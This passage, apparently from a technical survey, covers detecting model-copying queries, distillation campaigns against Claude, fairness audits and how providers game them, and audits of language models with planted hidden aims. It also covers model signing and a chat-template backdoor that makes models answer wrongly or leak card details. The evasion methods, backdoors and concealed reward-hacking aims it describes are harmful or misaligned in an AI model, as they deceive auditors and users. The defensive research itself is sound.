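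Later copying methods avoid the pattern that PRADA detects. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is unsuitable against KnockoffNets, which queries the target with natural images from another collection, and against methods that generate all their queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew PRADA's threshold could evade detection by adding three to ten times as many queries.

### Nearest neighbours in an account's history

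*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defense meant to catch attackers while they are still searching for an adversarial example. It uses a second network, called a similarity encoder, trained to turn each image into 256 numbers that stay nearly the same when someone rotates, crops or brightens the image. Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, since a slight rotation changes many pixel values.

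The defence stores these codes separately for each account. When a query arrives, it finds the 50 nearest codes in the account's history and averages their distances. An average below the threshold means the account has sent too many similar images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone submitted them all in random order. After an alarm, the operator closes the account and clears its history.

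One study tested a defence that stores queries against two attacks on a classifier of small colour images, letting the attacker open a new account after each alarm. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. NES, which estimates the gradient from random nearby images, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks triggered about one alarm per 51 queries. The defence needs 50 stored queries before it can raise an alarm, so it raised them almost as early as it could.

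Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the defence works only if opening hundreds of accounts is expensive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that each account would need something like a valid credit card or phone number. They also noted that the defence can't detect attacks developed entirely on a surrogate model, because these don't send the target a sequence of similar queries. They suggested combining the defence with training on adversarial examples from other networks.

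### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Blacklight compares each image with recent queries from every account, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. To make this fast, it reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the colour values coarsely, which removes tiny changes.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for some types of image). A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
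3. It combines each run with a secret random value and applies a hash function, which turns data into a random-looking number that is hard to reverse.
4. It stores the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.

Blacklight rejects a query if the new image shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored image. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so it removes about 0.3 of the 50 hashes on average. More generally, if D of N runs differ between two images, the expected number of matches is at most 50 × (1 − D/N). Two images that differ in 90% of their runs would share at most about five hashes on average, far below the threshold.

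Li and colleagues tested Blacklight by running five attacks against four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack succeeded, usually within seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. The false positive rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Some would have failed anyway, because even without a defence, four of the five attacks on the digit classifier took more than 100,000 queries in at least half of their runs. The small-image classifier is a better test, because the median number of queries needed there without a defence ranged from only 760 to 6,447 across attacks.

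Li and colleagues also tested the nearest-neighbour defence on that classifier. It flagged less than 2% of attack queries and let 78–100% of persistent attacks succeed. The low share of flagged queries is mostly a result of the design, because the defence clears its history after each alarm and needs about 52 queries to raise the next one, so it can flag only about one query in 52, or 1.9%. The high success rate is the more serious problem, since it shows that persistent attackers can usually get past this defence when new accounts cost them nothing.

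### Adaptive attackers and later replies

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could adapt to four such defences, including Blacklight and the nearest-neighbour method. Adapting raised their success rate from near 0% against the best defence to almost 100% on several datasets. Li and colleagues, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner, had each tested their own defence against attackers who knew about it, and had found that it held up. Good results from a defence's own designers are therefore weak evidence that it will withstand new attacks.

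Hostile querying is hard to spot partly because detectors that catch more disguised attacks also tend to flag more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) formalises this trade-off and derives upper bounds on the detection rate. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes the trade-off in existing detectors as poor and proposes a new way to train the similarity measure.

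*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes detecting attacks using the probabilities that the model returns over time as well as the similarity of the inputs. It also discusses an earlier method, which flags accounts that send many inputs whose two most probable labels are almost equally likely. Barreno and colleagues had suggested much the same method in 2006. Its weakness is that an attacker whose queries have reached the boundary between two labels may already be close to success.

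*D-ADD* describes effective, easily deployed protection against the latest model-copying methods as an unsolved problem. The evidence does not yet show that any stateful defence reliably stops an attacker who knows how it works, though the newer detectors may well be improvements.

### Copying language models through thousands of accounts

In 2026, AI companies reported copying on a much larger scale. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from using it to copy its model, Claude. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million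 of the exchanges.

The warning signs of someone copying a language model differ from those in PRADA's tests. The copier may want only the model's most valuable skills, and so may focus their queries on a few subjects instead of spreading them across all possible inputs. Anthropic looked for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at skills such as coding and using software tools, and for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. To attribute the traffic to particular companies, it used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

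Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five campaigns since March:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
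| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, reported by Lawfare, Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap only partly, so the figures are not directly comparable.

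Request volume per account is a poor signal of hostile querying. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged roughly 1,100 requests each per day if they carried all the traffic that Anthropic attributed to the company in that period. Resellers called proxy services supply many of these accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic says it now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group. It also uses classifiers to block suspicious requests and asks some users to prove their identity.

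Other American companies have made similar accusations. In testimony to a congressional committee, Mahmood described a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying, and Just Security reports that Google documented attempts against its Gemini models. Helen Toner, a researcher on US–China competition and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of the practice. In September, three US security agencies issued a joint warning naming six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

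The accused companies have made few public replies. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later included among the seven companies. Tian said distillation is widely used and called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. He questioned Anthropic's motives, but his comments do not settle whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

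Outsiders can't settle that question from the published reports because they can't inspect the account records, recount the exchanges or check the attribution to particular companies. Anthropic's reports also give no false positive rate for its detectors. The company competes with those it accuses, and in its February report it uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Unofficial resellers do sell access to models, and several companies and government agencies make claims similar to Anthropic's. That agreement makes large-scale copying likely, but Anthropic is the only source for the exact totals.

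### Privacy and honest users

Every stateful defence must store some information about its users' queries. PRADA stores some of the inputs, which take up about 30 megabytes for an honest traffic-sign client who sends 6,000 images. The nearest-neighbour defence stores only encodings of images, partly because Chen, Carlini and Wagner saw a privacy risk in keeping the images for longer than necessary. Blacklight stores hashes and can delete them daily. Li and colleagues estimated that even an attacker who waited for each deletion would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

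Monitoring a language model can expose much more. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Its investigators found passwords, internal company documents and surveillance data in these requests. The customers thought they were using a different company's model and probably didn't know that Anthropic had received their data.

Honest users can also look like attackers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which are naturally almost identical. Under Blacklight's published rule, two strangers who submit the same popular photograph would trigger an alarm, because identical images have identical fingerprints. Li and colleagues chose to reject single queries instead of banning accounts, so a user rejected by mistake loses only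 one answer. Bans can do more harm when accounts are pooled, because proxy services often use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, who may lose their service along with the thief.

Auditors are especially likely to set off these alarms, because testing a model for unfair treatment can require many nearly identical inputs. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. People copying models exploited these routes most often, but honest outside researchers use them too.

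## How auditors test a model from outside, and how a test can be gamed

Auditors query a model to find out how it treats people, or whether it behaves as its provider claims. Many audits of decision systems use paired testing, which *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) illustrates with a nightclub. Campaigners who suspect that the bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour send several guests who differ only in skin colour. Similarly, an auditor can submit two applications to a loan model that are identical except for the applicant's sex.

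Software makes the comparison cleaner, because the auditor can hold every other field exactly constant. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair with different answers proves that sex affected the decision. But a model that never receives the applicant's sex can still treat men and women differently through related details, such as occupation, which a paired test leaves unchanged. To measure this, auditors compare two groups' approval rates among real applicants. The difference is called the demographic parity gap. A gap does not prove unfair treatment, since the groups may also differ in income or debt.

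### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 65% of women. In a small sample, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The auditor first chooses the test's false positive rate, here called the significance level, and its power. With the usual choices of 5% and 80%, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

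The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen significance and power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap half as large requires about four times as many cases.

Paired tests need far fewer cases if the protected detail directly affects the decision. If changing "man" to "woman" on every application lowered the approval rate from 70% to 65%, at least 5% of pairs would receive two different answers. A random sample of 59 pairs would then have a 95% chance of including at least one such pair.

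Random testing is much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault appears on a share p of prompts, n random prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a fault on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts finds nothing about 90% of the time, since 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905. Testers need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A backdoor's trigger can be far rarer than this, so testers who suspect a backdoor try to find the trigger itself, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) do in *ToxScreen*.

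### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan showed that explanations of each decision, which might reduce the number of queries auditors need, cannot replace testing when the provider is dishonest. For example, a bouncer who rejects a guest because of skin colour can blame the guest's white shoes. The guest knows only that they wore white shoes and were rejected, and the explanation fits both facts.

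A provider that gives a customer a single explanation can decide on forbidden grounds and present a permitted rule instead. This is possible because some rule that uses only permitted details always gives that customer the same decision as the real model. At worst, the rule rejects this customer's exact combination of permitted details and accepts every other. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted details agree with any one decision, so the provider has many to choose from.

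If a bouncer turns someone away and falsely blames their white shoes, the lie is exposed when someone else in white shoes gets in. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two inputs that match on every permitted detail but receive different answers. They proved that a model has at least one such pair if it uses forbidden details, and none if it doesn't. Looking for such a pair amounts to paired testing.

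To see how hard the search is, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records, then replaced some of the details of 50 customers with those of other customers. Replacing employment, age, foreign status, and sex and personal status together changed the answer in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. They report that a tester would need 160 pairs to detect the combined effect with 99% confidence, and 2,555 to detect the effect of sex and personal status alone. By the formula for rare faults, those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and about 110 and 1,700 pairs are enough for 99%. A provider that limits queries per customer can make even these numbers hard to reach.

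### Choosing informative queries

Estimating the demographic parity gap to within ε by random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². Yan and Zhang (2022) asked in *Active Fairness Auditing* whether an auditor could use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. This approach, called active auditing, relies on knowing what type of model the provider uses.

Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income threshold, and knows how incomes are distributed among men and women. Seven bisection queries narrow the threshold to less than a hundredth of the income range. The auditor can calculate both approval rates from the population figures. Estimating the rates to within one percentage point by random sampling would take on the order of 10,000 queries.

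Yan and Zhang's algorithm keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far. It picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, and stops when the remaining models' gaps all lie within 2ε of one another. The midpoint of their range is then within ε of the true gap. The auditor does not have to identify the exact model. For example, if nobody earns between 40,000 and 45,000 dollars, every income threshold in that range gives the same gap, so the auditor can stop without finding the exact threshold. No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case, but computing the best query is intractable. Yan and Zhang therefore also designed a practical randomised version, which increases the number of queries by at most logarithmic factors.

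An active auditor can nearly copy the model, which gives a company a reason to refuse the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that contain one person from each protected group, so the auditor never sees the model's answer for an individual.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider might pass an audit with one model and then deploy another. Yan and Zhang assume that the new model must repeat the answers given during the audit, because the auditor could send the same queries again. Their audit stops once every model that fits those answers has nearly the same gap, so switching to another such model would change the gap little.

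The protection fails when a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, because an auditor then can't infer its answer for one person from its answer for another. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling for such models. If the audit covers a share a of one group and b of the other, the replacement's gap between the groups can lie anywhere in a range of width 2 − (a + b). Auditing 10% of each group still leaves a range of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

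A provider can choose a model that leaves more room for manipulation and lose little accuracy. Godinot and colleagues tested four families of models on three datasets. Within each family, they compared the most accurate type of model with the type that left the most room for manipulation. The difference in accuracy was under 1%, except for decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 pupils. But the most accurate types were often easy to audit, so the danger comes mainly from providers that choose a model in order to evade audits.

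Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company could widen the gap between two groups without changing any answer an auditor has checked. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 people in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another, a gap of 10 percentage points. A new model could widen the gap by approving the 400 people refused in the first group and refusing the 500 approved in the second, a total of 900 changes. An auditor with 200 queries can block at most 200 of these changes, and the other 700 can widen the gap by 70 points, to 80. This worst case assumes that the company can change any unaudited answer at will. In their experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the shifts were smaller and shrank further as the audit grew, but did not disappear.

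All these results concern a single audit. A second audit with new random queries would reveal the change, provided the company could not tell the auditor's queries from its customers'.

### Answering the auditor differently

Companies often know when they are being audited, because regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

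Faking a fairness result takes very few changed answers. In a group of n people, one changed answer moves the approval rate by 1/n. If an audit covers two groups of 200 people each, two changed answers can hide a gap of one percentage point.

An auditor who already knows some of the correct answers has a better chance of noticing when a provider games the test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that auditors collect their own labelled examples and keep them private. The auditor checks the provider's answers for fairness and counts how often those answers disagree with the labels. Answers that look fair but contain too many errors suggest manipulation.

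The method assumes that an honest model is accurate enough to pass the check; otherwise, the auditor will accuse honest providers. It also assumes that the provider doesn't know what the auditor knows, because a provider who did could choose answers that pass both checks. Finally, the labels themselves must show a gap between the groups, or the method has no power against the best manipulation.

Even when these conditions hold, a dishonest provider can cheat, because honest models also make mistakes. Suppose the auditor tolerates errors on 15% of cases and the provider's real model errs on 12%. In an audit of 1,000 people split evenly between two groups, the provider can add 30 wrong answers without exceeding the limit. That can shift the gap between the groups by six percentage points.

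In experiments on US census data and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a provider could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 points. They then set the error limit using the most accurate model they had trained for each task, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap a provider could hide fell to almost zero when the task was to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, because this task is easy and the auditor could set a strict limit. In the other three set-ups shown, the provider could still hide some unfairness with 5,000 queries.

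### Hiding the auditor's queries

Godinot and colleagues (2026) try to stop the provider from learning which answers the auditor will check. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the provider labels all of them and commits to its answers cryptographically. The auditor then reads a random selection using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up database entries without revealing to the owner which ones. The auditor also includes "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's real output, for instance from querying the public service. If the provider's answer to a canary differs from that output, the auditor can tell that the answers were manipulated.

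Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a provider that wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 canaries:

| Data and protected attribute | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending, race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is so low for hate speech because the gap is small and the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the cases, so 26 changed answers out of 36,450 are enough to remove the gap.

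The improvement depends on the provider being cautious. Because the provider cannot see the sample, the calculation assumes it removes the whole gap instead of half, which doubles the share of answers it changes. A provider willing to fail the audit about half the time could change the same share as in an ordinary audit, with the same risk of being caught. The provider also knows the agreed cases and can still treat them differently from its real customers.

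### Language models with planted aims

An auditor usually knows what to measure in a loan model, but with a language model may first have to work out what is wrong. Researchers practise this in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and other groups try to discover it.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this aim. The team that failed had only query access. The others could also examine the model's weights and training data, so it is unclear which of these made the difference, and four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. *AuditBench* also cites another 2025 game, in which query access was not enough to identify models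 that deliberately performed badly on tests of their abilities.

Human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated investigator that uses Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56 models for it to investigate. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

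The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They planted it through either example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method used replies that hid the behaviour. The stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end of each run, it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

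| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Query | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Query | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Query | 51.6% |
| None | Query | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Query | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Weight | 22.3% |

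In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the tester writes the start of the target's reply. A helper model generated many varied prompts for each of the three best tools. Without the helper, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

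The investigator exposed the target's bias towards Anthropic staff by having it write the user's messages. The target produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated staff from different companies. The investigator identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so when it could only chat with the target.

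The tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models trained on invented documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The hardest targets were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, and on these no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

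These success rates probably overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew this, so the benchmark doesn't measure a false positive rate. Allowing the investigator ten guesses also makes success easier. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted through narrow training may leave clearer traces than aims that develop during ordinary training.

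### Petri and its successors

Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, is an open-source tool that searches for many kinds of bad behaviour at once. A researcher writes a short instruction, an auditor model turns it into a simulated scenario and talks with the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an instruction to invent a new pretext for a harmful request. The judge gives 1 point for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete help.

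Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 instructions. Petri elicited behaviours including deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine human oversight. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The tool's documentation, quoted in *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used*, describes it as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

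Petri's results depend heavily on its instructions. In AuditBench, its default instructions mostly produced scenarios about high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with many of the planted behaviours. Investigators who read summaries of the transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as those who could only chat with it, and many pursued irrelevant ideas from the summaries. But the transcripts helped with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without.

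Invented scenarios can also contain signs that they are tests, as The Decoder noted when Petri came out. A model may then behave better than it would in real use, even if its provider has done nothing to game the audit. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, along with 70 more scenarios.

Other tools start from records of real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes LURE, which replays a real session and adds a single request designed to test the model's behaviour. The paper's own method also starts from a real transcript, but its auditor model can continue the conversation for several turns, which can bring out behaviour that a single request would miss. Gram, another 2026 tool, uses an auditor model instructed to observe the target instead of trying to provoke it.

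### How much access auditors need

The evidence on rare faults and manipulated answers supports Casper and colleagues' view that a rigorous audit needs more than query access. Godinot and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their proof about flexible models. They want regulators to have more than query access, or to require certificates, which are proofs about a model that an outsider can check easily. Cryptographic certificates can keep the model secret, but they need the provider's cooperation and can require heavy computation.

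In AuditBench, the best query tools beat every tool that used activations, but this doesn't show that query access is sufficient. The comparison covers a handful of tools used by one automated investigator. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the raw output of the activation tools was too long and noisy for the investigator to use without several stages of filtering. Nobody was intercepting the queries and changing the answers. The best query tools also need the provider to let the tester bypass the chat format or write part of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. AuditBench does show that weight access is of limited use without good tools.

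Outside testing is practical because it needs little cooperation from the provider and covers the whole live system. An auditor who holds the weights can instead run any number of tests in private, so the provider cannot recognise the queries or adjust the answers. But a dishonest provider could hand over one model and serve another, so even an auditor with the weights has to query the live service to check that it is running the same model.

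## Checking that the model being served is the one promised

A customer who wants to know whether they are getting the promised model needs to check that the files match the ones the developer published and that the server uses those files to answer requests. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer mainly needs to check the files. A customer of a remote service usually can't see the files and has to judge from the answers.

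### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash reduces a file of any size to a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can recompute it and check that the two match. The check fails if an attacker controls the download page, because they can replace the published hash along with the file.

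Digital signatures fix this. The developer signs the hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for altered files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format and size. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for a later version, the tool first checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the model's files and compares them with the signed ones.

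The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user names the expected signer when checking a model. Sigstore also records every signing in a public log that only allows additions, so developers can look for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

A valid signature shows where a model came from, not that the model is harmless. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says the aim is to confirm that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". If the creators intended a backdoor, the signature is just as valid. The contractor who poisoned the loan model's training data could sign the result, and every later check would succeed. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper on the supply chain for open models, lists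 models trained on poisoned data among the risks and suggests that publishers also use Sigstore to prove facts about their datasets. Finding a backdoor in the published weights requires other methods, such as reconstructing the trigger.

### A backdoor in the chat template

Signatures also help less when the file a user downloads is not the one the developer released. Developers typically publish full-precision weights, and volunteers compress them into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. Compression changes every hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models. Each file bundles the weights with a chat template, the small program that formats conversations for the model.

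Fogel and colleagues' backdoor takes fewer than ten extra lines in this template. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase appeared, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each of the eighteen models 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the clean or the altered template and with or without the phrase. Accuracy fell sharply only when the altered template and the phrase were used together. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, a model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, instead of the priesthood.

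The consequences can be worse when a model controls other software. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent an altered template that reacted to the words on a checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test customer's card details to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout.

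Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files, because the scans look for malware and unsafe code and the template contained only ordinary formatting instructions. But a template is readable text, so a user can compare it line by line with the developer's published version. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. Its main weakness is false positives, because many companies legitimately edit templates to add their own instructions. The researchers also describe a scanner that looks for the typical structure of a template backdoor. It would have caught both of their altered files, but an attacker who expected such a scanner could evade it. When they published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes software for running models, had committed to a fix.

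### Changes after loading

A server that starts with the right files can still end up running altered weights. Computers often store a weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits set the scale. Switching the most significant of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16 = 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused such changes on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor that some cloud services rent out. They used Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that electric charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips a bit there. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four on five image classifiers. Two of the four flips changed the bit that sets the scale, and either one alone cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to below 0.1%. The other two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage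 points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were usually enough.

The attack works only if the attacker's program shares the processor with the victim's and memory error correction is off. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on two other NVIDIA processors, an A100 and an RTX 3080, and couldn't determine why. Turning on error correction stops the attack on the A6000, but it uses 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%.

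An operator would soon notice a classifier that gets everything wrong, but a more careful attacker could try something less visible. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips in ordinary computer memory to plant backdoors. Hashing the files on disk would detect neither attack, because both leave the files unchanged. The operator would have to check the weights in memory while the model runs.

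### Why simple comparisons fail

Signing tools protect stored files, but as Sharif notes in a draft proposal for a signing standard, they do not cover the answers a server gives. A customer who can only send queries might run the published model locally and look for identical answers. Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models, using settings that always pick the most probable token. Over 100 prompts, no answer from any remote service exactly matched the local one. This is because different software and hardware round numbers differently, which can change which token is picked, and one changed token alters everything that follows.

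Other simple checks fail. Asking a model for its name is unreliable because a hidden instruction can make it give a false one. Benchmark scores barely change when a provider uses a compressed copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and a version stored at half the precision scored 77.8%. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish the original model's answers from the compressed copy's, but they did no better than guessing.

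Token probabilities give a much stronger signal when the provider returns them, but they vary slightly between machines, and a provider who wants to hide a substitution can stop returning them. The tests below need only text.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison between two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a reference model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then

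distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each set, the two answers match in two positions. Between the sets, two of the four pairings match in one position and two match in none, for an average of 0.5. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be zero on average.

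To judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recomputes the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the test flags the service. Four answers are far too few for this test because they can form only three different pairs of sets, so even the most extreme result would come up a third of the time.

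With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning, even when Gao and colleagues had trained the model on code and tested it on encyclopaedia articles. Swapping in a completely different model was easiest to detect, with 100% power for every pair among 13 models except some pairs within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

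In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a commonly accepted 16-bit version. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two.

A flagged endpoint doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse or the provider dishonest, because the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks, and a provider's software can change the answers unintentionally. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Gao and colleagues disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all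 passed, and said they had not shared the work with any provider before publication.

A provider can weaken the test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from compressed copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it is designed to flag an honest provider.

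### The rank-based uniformity test

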